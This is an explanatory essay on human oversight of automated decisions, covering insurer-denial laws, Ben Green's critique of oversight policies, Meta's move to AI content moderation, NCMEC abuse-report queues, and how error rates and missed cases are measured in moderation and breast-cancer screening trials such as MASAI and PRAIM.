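Some US states regulate health insurers' use of software to refuse care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

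Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

Both laws address weaknesses of the PxDx process. California requires directors to consider a patient's history, which a director who sees only two billing codes has not done. Arizona requires individual review, and signing 50 denials in ten seconds is hard to describe that way. But a director in either state could open each file, spend 20 seconds on it and sign. Whether that complies depends on the meaning of words such as "consider" and "independent", and an outsider who sees only the signed letter cannot check how the director reviewed the file. State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund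 themselves, which come under federal law.

### Time limits on waiting but none on haste

None of these laws sets a maximum caseload, a minimum time per case or a duty to report how many cases are waiting for review. Any time limits in them or in related rules are maximums. An organisation in the UK has a month to answer a request for human intervention, and US insurers have deadlines for answering requests for treatment. A team at 117% utilisation that can neither hire nor reduce what comes in can meet such a deadline only by spending less time on each case. A law that protects people from waiting then leads to the rushed reviews that another law is supposed to prevent.

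Cases differ too much for one fixed minimum to suit them all, which gives legislators a reason not to set one. Reporting duties would avoid that problem, because organisations would only have to disclose their figures.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose their backlogs. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms must also report how many people they employ to moderate content, by language. These figures aren't enough to calculate the queue. Little's law multiplies the arrival rate by the average wait, and a median can hide a backlog. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints a day and decides 90% of them in one day and the rest in 60 days. Using the median of one day gives a queue of about 1,000 complaints, but the average is 6.9 days,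 so about 6,900 are waiting.

In its document, the Dutch regulator asks organisations the relevant questions, including how much time reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess each day and whether they must assess a minimum number. The regulator describes the document as a tool, not a checklist, and organisations do not have to publish their answers.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

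All of these rules are based on the assumption that a properly equipped reviewer would catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, rejects that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human input be meaningful.

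Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they follow bad advice or override good advice, even after explanations or training. He also argues that the policies do harm in two ways. Oversight makes governments willing to adopt tools they would otherwise have considered too unreliable, and when a tool fails, the blame falls on the front-line official instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

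Suppose an agency's software is wrong in 10% of cases, and the agency approves it on the assumption that reviewers will catch nine in ten errors, leaving 1% of final decisions wrong. If tired or hurried reviewers catch only two in ten, 8% of final decisions are wrong. The agency would probably have refused the software if it had expected that error rate.

European regulators have adopted much of this criticism. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that human oversight can make up for a defective system, and warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect staff to find the errors. The Dutch regulator cites Green and the researcher Ben Wagner for the warning that human intervention can act as "a band-aid" on a process that is already broken.

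The EDPS also lists what effective oversight requires. One requirement, that the reviewer's intentions fit the role, has no clear counterpart in the legal tests. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. It writes that staff had the theoretical power to override the notices and understood them well enough to do so, but management rewarded the volume of notices issued. Staff could therefore have met the conditions of authority and competence without protecting anyone.

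Green proposes instead to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

### Contestability, accountability and stricter duties

Defenders of human review can argue that it does more than catch errors. People affected by a decision need someone who can hear their side, and a human reviewer can consider facts that the software never received. When software blocks drivers without human involvement, they have nobody to persuade. Reviews on request also provide evidence about the software, and the ICO advises organisations to monitor them because frequent reversals may point to a fault.

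This is a good argument for a right to a human after the decision, which the ICO calls human intervention. It is a much weaker argument for human involvement in every decision before it takes effect, which is Green's main target. A government could accept all of his criticism and still give everyone a right to contest decisions. But the right helps only those who use it, and few patients appeal an insurer's refusal.

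Accountability is a weaker argument for human review. A named reviewer gives the public someone to hold responsible, but that person may have the least control over the threshold, the staffing and the software. The Dutch regulator therefore wants the organisation to keep ultimate responsibility, and it opposes punishing reviewers who overrule the algorithm and turn out to be wrong.

The more promising reply is that existing duties fail because they are vague. Reviewers in Allegheny County could compare the score with the caller's account, and they caught some wrong scores, so the task can be done under good conditions. A law could require an organisation to show that those conditions exist. The Dutch regulator suggests ways to check, such as slipping deliberately misleading results into the queue to see whether reviewers notice, or having them decide some cases without the algorithm. The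 ICO's work on recruitment also shows that a regulator can detect a nominal review without enforcing a minimum review time, by asking which candidates the manager actually looked at.

The employers in that study, however, sincerely thought that they complied, and so far no law requires them to run such tests. Green's demand for evidence before deployment and the case for stricter duties lead to much the same rule, that an organisation must measure how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch at their real workload. If they catch too few, stricter duties would oblige the organisation to improve the review, while Green would also have it consider giving up the software.

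## Replacing reviewers with AI in content moderation

Green recommends that organisations reconsider software that their reviewers cannot check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is instead keeping the software and replacing many of the reviewers. It does have a problem to solve, because users report more posts than its staff can read, and a reported post usually stays up if nobody reviews it.

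### How platforms rank posts for review

Meta orders the posts that wait for human review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. These criteria can conflict. Suppose a platform gave each post a likelihood, a severity score and a forecast of further views, and ranked posts by multiplying the three:

| Post | Likelihood of a violation | Severity | Further views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
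| Nude image that is going viral | 95% | 2 | 200,000 | 380,000 |
| Threat against one person | 60% | 100 | 500 | 30,000 |
| Slur in a small group | 50% | 10 | 300 | 1,500 |

The nude image is reviewed first, although the threat is 50 times as severe on this scale. Multiplying severity by views makes sense when each viewer suffers some of the harm, but a threat endangers its target however few people see it. A platform can give threats their own queue if its software recognises them.

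In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. According to *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Meta moderation, Meta reviewed neither threat promptly. The journalist got a review by complaining to Meta employees she knew. Meta first removed a different post about her, and identified the threats only when it looked a second time. The delay may have had nothing to do with how Meta ranked posts for review.

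Ranking also determines which cases wait when there are too few reviewers. If a team receives 585 flags a day and can review 500, working in order of arrival would make everyone wait longer each week. If the team always took the highest-ranked case, it would review 500 flags on the day they arrived and never reach the other 85, because 500 higher-ranked flags would arrive the next morning. After 30 days, 2,550 cases would be waiting under either method, but under ranking they would all be from the bottom of the ranking.

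Delay undermines the review of a post more than the review of a tax return. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, removing it after six hours prevents half of its views, and removing it after a day prevents 6%. After five days, almost no views remain to prevent. Closing a report unread at that point does the audience little harm, but it still fails the person the post targets.

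Meta has closed user reports without reviewing them. Some users received a message that "we weren't able to review your report this time" because of high volume, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD called the practice "gravely concerning". A platform that closes the reports it cannot reach would show no backlog if it counted only waiting cases.

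AI could remove the cause of the shortage, which in the earlier queue formulas is that a team has a fixed amount of review time and hiring raises it slowly. Meta (2026) says its newer AI systems can "increase capacity in any language based on need". If so, every report could get a decision almost at once, including the 85 that no person would have reached. The main concerns would then be how often those decisions are wrong and who corrects them.

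### YouTube in 2020

In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without review. That software was much weaker than what platforms have now. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could instead have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

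| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

The success rates come from YouTube, and the number of reinstated videos is calculated from them. The appeal counts come from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, and the earlier removal total comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. YouTube says it more than doubled its removals, but the rise is 87% based on Tubefilter's total. Software found 95% of the problematic videos that YouTube removed at first detection, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

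Creators appealed about as often as before, at just under 3% of removals, but won twice as often. YouTube reinstated 163,000 videos, so it made at least that many mistakes in the quarter. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, there would have been 5.7 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people with good cases are more likely to appeal. However, YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for videos removed without human review, so creators had less reason to appeal.

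The figures do not isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube also accepted lower accuracy in policy areas such as violent extremism and child safety in order to catch more. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and included dares and other videos posted innocently. Still, the reviewers had clearly been useful. YouTube says that in a normal quarter they found no violation in millions of videos that software had flagged.

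Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the second quarter of 2020, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Users had appealed about 8,100 such removals in the first quarter, but they appealed none in the second because Meta had so few reviewers that it seriously limited appeals. Without appeals, Instagram's figures didn't reveal mistaken removals the way YouTube's overturn rate did in the same months.

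### What Meta has changed since 2025

At the start of 2025, Meta announced that it wanted fewer wrongful removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so this could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

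These figures describe the older mix of software and people. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would move to more advanced AI and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. It reported several early results:

- One system found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The scammers were trying to trick people into giving away their login details.
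- Another caught twice as much violating sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.

The scam result may be the most important, because it concerns cases that reviewers never saw and only a better first pass can catch. But Meta's announcement does not give the number of harmless messages or accounts the system blocked to stop those 5,000 attempts.

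Meta says people will still decide appeals against disabled accounts, handle reports to the police, and make other "high-impact decisions". They also write the policies and evaluate the models. The company says it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only when it consistently does better than current methods.

By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the shift to 2025, which would put much of it before the March announcement. Either way, the change has been faster than "the next few years" suggests.

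Meta replied to the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than reviewers and find 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 removals, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. If the AI finds 10% more violations, it makes 990 correct removals, and if the share of wrong removals falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, it makes 94 wrong ones. Both results are better, but the number of wrong removals falls by only 6%. The claim's value also depends on who judged the disputed cases.

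Meta's moderation models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta had used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not necessarily hold for its replacement. As people decide fewer cases, they also produce fewer new examples for training and testing later models. YouTube gave this as a reason for keeping human review in 2020.

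If AI takes over the easier half of review requests, the reviewers' work falls by less than half. For example, if easy cases take 30 seconds and hard ones take 90, 75% of the work remains. A team that was at 80% utilisation would then be at 90% after losing a third of its staff, and at 120% after losing half. At 120%, there would be a growing backlog of the cases that most need a person.

### What employees and users report

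*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays accounts that Meta employees gave the Guardian in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or even half of their former staff. They said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Meta denied any political bias in enforcement and repeated that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. It had given the same figure in June, but now attributed it to its "latest tests". The employees were anonymous and some may have had reason to resent the job cuts, but they work close to the systems, and their complaint about languages could be true even if Meta's average is correct.

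Suppose nine in ten posts are in languages the AI handles well, and its error rate for those posts falls from 10% to 8%. For the other tenth, it rises from 10% to 15%. The overall error rate is then 8.7%, which is 13% lower, but people posting in the other languages are 50% more likely to be affected by a mistake. Meta says its systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this does not show how accurate they are in each language.

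Published results by language would help resolve this. The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for something similar soon after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues see potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to the worst material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urge Meta to share its test results so the public can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

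Several mistakes happened during elections. Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting. The next day it blamed its network security systems, which it said had detected an AI tool reading profiles. If the second explanation is right, the case is little evidence of how well AI judges posts. It still shows that a later correction may not undo much of the harm, since organisers got the account back after the busiest part of the day.

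In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted its reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Wallace reports that the measures Meta described to the court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. So Meta can provide quick human review when it is under court scrutiny. Like the journalist who knew Meta employees, the campaigns had a way to reach a person that most users lack.

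### The work that moves to appeals

As with the UK's right to human review on request, automating the first decision saves reviewers' time only if few people appeal. Suppose software removes all 585 posts that the example's first pass flags each day, and that it is as precise as Meta's on Facebook, so about 59 removals are wrong. Reviewing these posts before removal would take 94 hours. If 3% of the authors appeal, as on YouTube, reviewers have 18 cases, which take less than three hours.

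Even if all 18 appeals were justified and reviewers granted every one, 41 wrongful removals a day would stand. A higher appeal rate would let reviewers correct more of them but would also bring back the queue.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its 2026 case about disabled accounts, in addition to the complaints it had received since 2020. The Board agreed with Meta's ban but criticised how the company handles such cases. It found that delays had undermined due process for the account's owner, who might otherwise have had more chances to correct his behaviour. It wants platforms to give detailed reasons for disabling an account, disclose the role of automation, and let people explain in writing why they are appealing. It also wants platforms to prioritise human review "in edge cases".

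Who picks the edge cases matters a lot, because if software sends reviewers only the appeals it scores with low confidence, they never see its high-confidence mistakes. The same is true of any two-threshold pipeline.

Meta promises a human decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but does not mention appeals against removed posts. The EU bans fully automated decisions on both kinds of appeal. Outside the EU, the same model that removed a user's post could also decide the appeal.

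### The work that moves to the police

Some decisions are made outside the platform. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, and since 2024 also the online enticement and trafficking of children, to a national clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its staff sort the reports and pass them to police forces around the world. The platform's software does the first screening, and investigators work through the queue at the end.

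NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies submitted all but about 170,000 of them. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. About 1.9 million reports, or 5,200 a day, concerned a specific US state. If each of these took an hour to assess, the assessments alone would take about 950 full-time investigators, not counting any work on the resulting cases.

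More than 10% of reports from companies, over two million, lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence had happened, so it could not refer them to a particular local force. It classed 4.5 million reports as "informational", meaning that they had too little detail to act on or that the image had gone viral and many people had already reported it.

Software can fill a review queue without helping anyone. Amazon's AI business submitted 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in data for training AI, and none was actionable, according to a letter from NCMEC to Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Companies also leave sorting work to NCMEC. They marked just over 11,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative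 AI (GAI)*.

Officers in the US network of child-protection task forces made the same complaint about Meta, telling a New Mexico court that most alerts from its platforms lack essential evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. The claim is based on testimony in a lawsuit rather than a count of alerts. Reports from Meta's apps rose from over 2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

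AI explains only part of this growth. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%, partly because the law had begun to require them. More reports may also mean that companies are finding more abuse, and a smaller queue would be no improvement if it left out reports of children in danger.

Whether a person at the company has looked at a file can matter more to police than the number of reports. If nobody has, US police and NCMEC need a warrant to open it, which can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*. A minute of a reviewer's time may therefore save an investigator a warrant application. Spending one minute on each of 2.6 million reports a quarter would take about 60 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Meta can afford that, but the work is among the most distressing that reviewers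 do, and sparing them from it is one of the best arguments for automation.

Some automation does shorten the police queue. Once an analyst has labelled an abuse image, NCMEC's software recognises copies of it by a digital fingerprint, so staff don't have to view them again. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. The software applies a label that a person has already given, and staff can spend the time saved on new images, where a child may still be in danger.

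Better reports also helped. In April 2026 Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together submitted more than 17 million reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*. NCMEC later told him that each company had worked to "significantly improve" its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neither NCMEC nor the senator is a neutral judge of the inquiry's success, but the improvement suggests that the companies could have included more information earlier.

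### Whether a lower error rate answers a wrongly banned user

If a platform's AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers did, that is a good reason to let it make first decisions, because fewer users will be wrongly banned. But citing the lower error rate does not help a user who knows their ban was a mistake and wants someone to correct it.

Appeals and first decisions matter to different people. Suppose human reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 removals wrong and AI gets 87 wrong, which is 13% fewer. Suppose also that a person hearing an appeal fails to correct one wrongful removal in ten, independently of the first decision, while an AI model reviewing its own decision on appeal repeats its first answer.

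| First decision | Appeal decided by | Wrong at first | Still wrong if everyone appeals | Still wrong if 3% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Another person | 100 | 10 | 97 |
| AI | A person | 87 | 9 | 85 |
| AI | The same AI | 87 | 87 | 87 |

When only 3% appeal, nearly all the difference in outcomes comes from the accuracy of the first decision, so AI is the better first reviewer whoever hears the appeals. A wrongly banned user who appeals has a one in ten chance of staying banned if a human hears the appeal, and is certain to stay banned if the same AI does. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a model would catch some of its own mistakes, particularly if the user supplied new facts, and a human's mistakes would not be fully independent of the AI's. The user would still do better with a second reviewer whose mistakes differ from the first one's.

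A fault in moderation software can also affect every similar case until someone notices, while a careless reviewer affects only the cases they handle. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in late 2025. Reviewers who hear appeals can notice such a fault because they see the same complaint repeatedly.

An average error rate also counts a deleted comment and a lost account as one mistake each, although an account may hold years of photographs or a person's business. The average can therefore fall while serious mistakes increase. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues at the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, recommend requiring human review before a permanent ban and publishing how often platforms reverse their decisions. They limit the human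 review requirement to established accounts that people run themselves. One person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, and if each had a right to a human reviewer, spammers could fill the queue and leave real users waiting.

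## How error rates are measured and what they miss

Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer errors than reviewers concerns a single step, but most cases pass through several, and the success rates of the steps multiply. In the 10,000-case example, the first pass flags 90 of the 100 true cases. If reviewers recognise 80% of the true cases in their queue, they catch 72:

pipeline sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

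Of 100 true cases a day, the software flags 90, and reviewers confirm 72 of those. The supplier can truthfully report a 90% detection rate and the review team 80%, but together they miss 28 cases. The software doesn't flag 10 of them, and reviewers dismiss the other 18.

Adding human review reduces wrongful action on harmless cases. If reviewers clear 90% of the 495 false flags, they act wrongly on about 50 harmless cases, and 59% of the cases they act on are true cases, compared with 15% of the flagged cases. When a pipeline acts only on cases flagged at every step, each added step makes it more precise and less sensitive.

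The multiplication is exact only if the reviewers' 80% comes from a test on cases the software had flagged. If the test also included true cases the software misses, the pipeline could catch as many as 80 when people and software tend to miss the same cases, or as few as 70 when they miss different ones.

### The errors among cleared cases

A reviewer who dismisses a true case leaves a file that someone can reopen, but software that clears one usually leaves only a low score among thousands of others. The first pass clears 9,415 cases a day, and only about one in 940 of them is true, so a random check of 100 a day would find a true case roughly every nine days. At 9.6 minutes each, those checks would take 16 hours a day, the full working day of two of the ten reviewers.

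After 20 working days, the team would have checked 2,000 cleared cases and found about two true ones. With so few found, the first pass could plausibly be missing anywhere from 1 to 34 true cases a day, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 73% to 99%. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises a true case after seeing hundreds of harmless ones, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful.

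Many organisations check only the flagged cases. This creates verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test's positive results are more likely to be followed up than its negative ones. In the example, an analyst who had only the investigated flags would count 90 true cases, all flagged, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. The analyst would also count 495 harmless cases, all flagged, and calculate a specificity of 0%.

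Adding the random checks doesn't fix this unless the analyst weights them. Over 20 days, the records would contain 1,800 true cases among the flags and two among the checked cleared cases, for an apparent sensitivity of 99.9%. But each checked case represents 94 cleared cases, so the two misses count as 188, and the estimate falls to the correct value of about 90%.

### What an overturn rate can show

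The overturn rate on appeal covers only the decisions people challenge, so it doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong overall. Suppose an organisation denies 1,000 claims, 10 people appeal and 8 of them win. The overturn rate is 80%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all 990 unchallenged denials were right, to 99.8%, if all 990 were wrong.

With a as the share of denials that people appeal and r as the overturn rate, the share of wrong denials lies between

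a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The width of the range is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of denials that are appealed. Even in Medicare Advantage, where patients appealed roughly 12% of denials and about 80% of those were reversed, the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. The formula also assumes that every appeal reaches the right result.

People with weak cases are usually the first to give up, so an organisation that makes appealing harder will probably raise its overturn rate, even if its initial decisions stay the same.

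Re-examining 100 randomly chosen denials would be far more informative than the ten appeals. If 30 were wrong, the true share of wrong denials would very likely be between 21% and 40%. The sample has to be random, which Coinbase's was not, because its audit covered contractors already under suspicion.

### Breast screening, where missed cancers surface

Breast screening measures its misses better than other fields with review queues, because a missed cancer usually grows until the woman notices it or a later screening finds it. Doctors then report it to a cancer registry, which researchers can match with the screening records. Cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round are called interval cancers.

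The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They classed 17% as cancers that the first readers should have caught and 41% as true negatives, with no visible signs of cancer. The rest showed faint or non-specific signs. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that about 20% of interval cancers in the UK programme are classed as missed in retrospect. Records of interval cancers can also be incomplete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found gaps in local UK databases and had to add known interval cancers to match the national rate.

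Even so, the counts are good enough to show that two radiologists miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read each exam.

#### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial compared that kind of double reading with a process in which software decides how many radiologists read each exam. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. The software, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to look at the images before switching on the marks.

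The screening results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the interval-cancer results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
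| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With software support, radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But the trial mainly tested whether software support would lead to more interval cancers, which surface between screenings. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of these in the software group. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they set this margin by weighing interval cancers against the workload. In this trial, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more women with an interval cancer.

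The software group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its non-inferiority margin but did not show that software reduces interval cancers.

The difference in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. However, sensitivity was calculated from about 420 known cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. Screening with software found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer surfaced afterwards in that group.

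Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The others are presumably cancers that were also present in the comparison group but that nobody had found by the end of follow-up. Later screening rounds will find some of these. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Each extra cancer found raises the software group's measured sensitivity, whether or not the woman benefited. The software group had more cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules (68 against 45), the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, though no more of the lowest grade. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

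#### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is more than four times as large as MASAI but not randomised. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those not using it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3.

Besides tagging exams as normal, the software had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

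The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are a clear case of verification bias. Unless someone else raised a concern, the women with rejected alerts had no further tests, so the study cannot show whether the radiologists were right. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out, but had no interval-cancer figures when they published.

The study's result also depends heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled more women with software than without it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), the opposite of the adjusted result. Some radiologists had used the software's viewer to read the exams tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. This concentrated suspicious cases in the unassisted group and forced the researchers to replace their original analysis plan. Their checks found no sign of remaining bias. In one of them, a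 placebo comparison, the apparent benefit nearly vanished, as it should.

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% gain in cancer detection, compared with 13% for the randomised and paired trials. They consider confounding the simplest explanation for the difference. But the 13% has a very wide margin of error, and MASAI's gain of 29% is larger than PRAIM's 17.6%. PRAIM's detection estimate looks reasonable to me only because a randomised trial also found a gain.

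### Why reading fell without a measured loss

MASAI cut readings almost by half by dropping the second reading for the 93% of exams that scored below 10. A radiologist still read every exam. Second readings find few cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which second readings added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

At that rate, dropping the second reading for all 53,043 women would miss about 23 cancers. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening had a score of 10, and the triage kept a second reader for exams with that score. If the cancers found by second readers follow the same pattern, the triage missed about three. It may have missed more, because second readers tend to find subtle cancers, which could well have lower scores. But even missing all 23 would be well below the 76 extra cancers found in the software group.

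The gain probably came from the marks and risk scores. The trial tested triage and detection support together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues also intended the scores to exploit the prevalence effect, so that readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and miss less on high-scoring ones. But readers might relax too much when reading low-scoring exams.

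The results also depended on the radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read exams alone. They were instructed to recall women whose exams the software scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

#### How much time it saves

Reducing readings by a given percentage reduces radiologists' total work by less. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated that reading screening exams takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway. Replacing one of the two readers with software would therefore save 4.5% of their time.

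The researchers allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman, so a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate would cancel the time saved by doing one fewer reading per woman. In MASAI the rate rose by only about 0.2 points, which would leave most of the saving. In Hovda and colleagues' most pessimistic scenario, the rate rises from 3.2% to 5.5%, and radiologists end up with more work than before.

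Whoever sets the triage threshold also decides how much work is saved, as Ciurescu and colleagues point out, so a 44% reduction reflects that choice and is not a property of the technology.

#### Whether the result carries over

Breast screening results may not carry over even from one hospital to the next. MASAI took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme where the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

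Outside screening, the larger problem is that no second measurement finds the missed cases. A bank could copy MASAI's design, halve its reviews and also report no measured loss, because missed money laundering, unlike a missed cancer, does not cause symptoms that lead to a later diagnosis in a registry. Harmful posts that nobody reports and wrongly granted claims that nobody reopens also go uncounted.

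MASAI also does not support pipelines in which no person sees the cleared cases. PRAIM comes closer because it modelled leaving normal-tagged exams unread. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the software group's 154,891 normal-tagged exams, or one in about 7,700. At that rate, randomly checking 100 cleared exams a day would take about 77 days to find one cancer. When misses are this rare, only following up everyone can measure them, and few organisations outside medicine can do that.

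### Flags on benefit claims

Welfare agencies face the opposite situation. Families whose payments stop soon contest false flags, but overpayments that the software overlooked stay hidden.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to choose housing benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk claims reviewed were being paid the wrong amount, and the department cited this figure when it launched the system nationally. After three years of use, the figure was one-third, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The campaign group, which obtained the data from the department, estimates that the needless checks cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 for each of the 200,000 people wrongly flagged, not counting the claimants' time.

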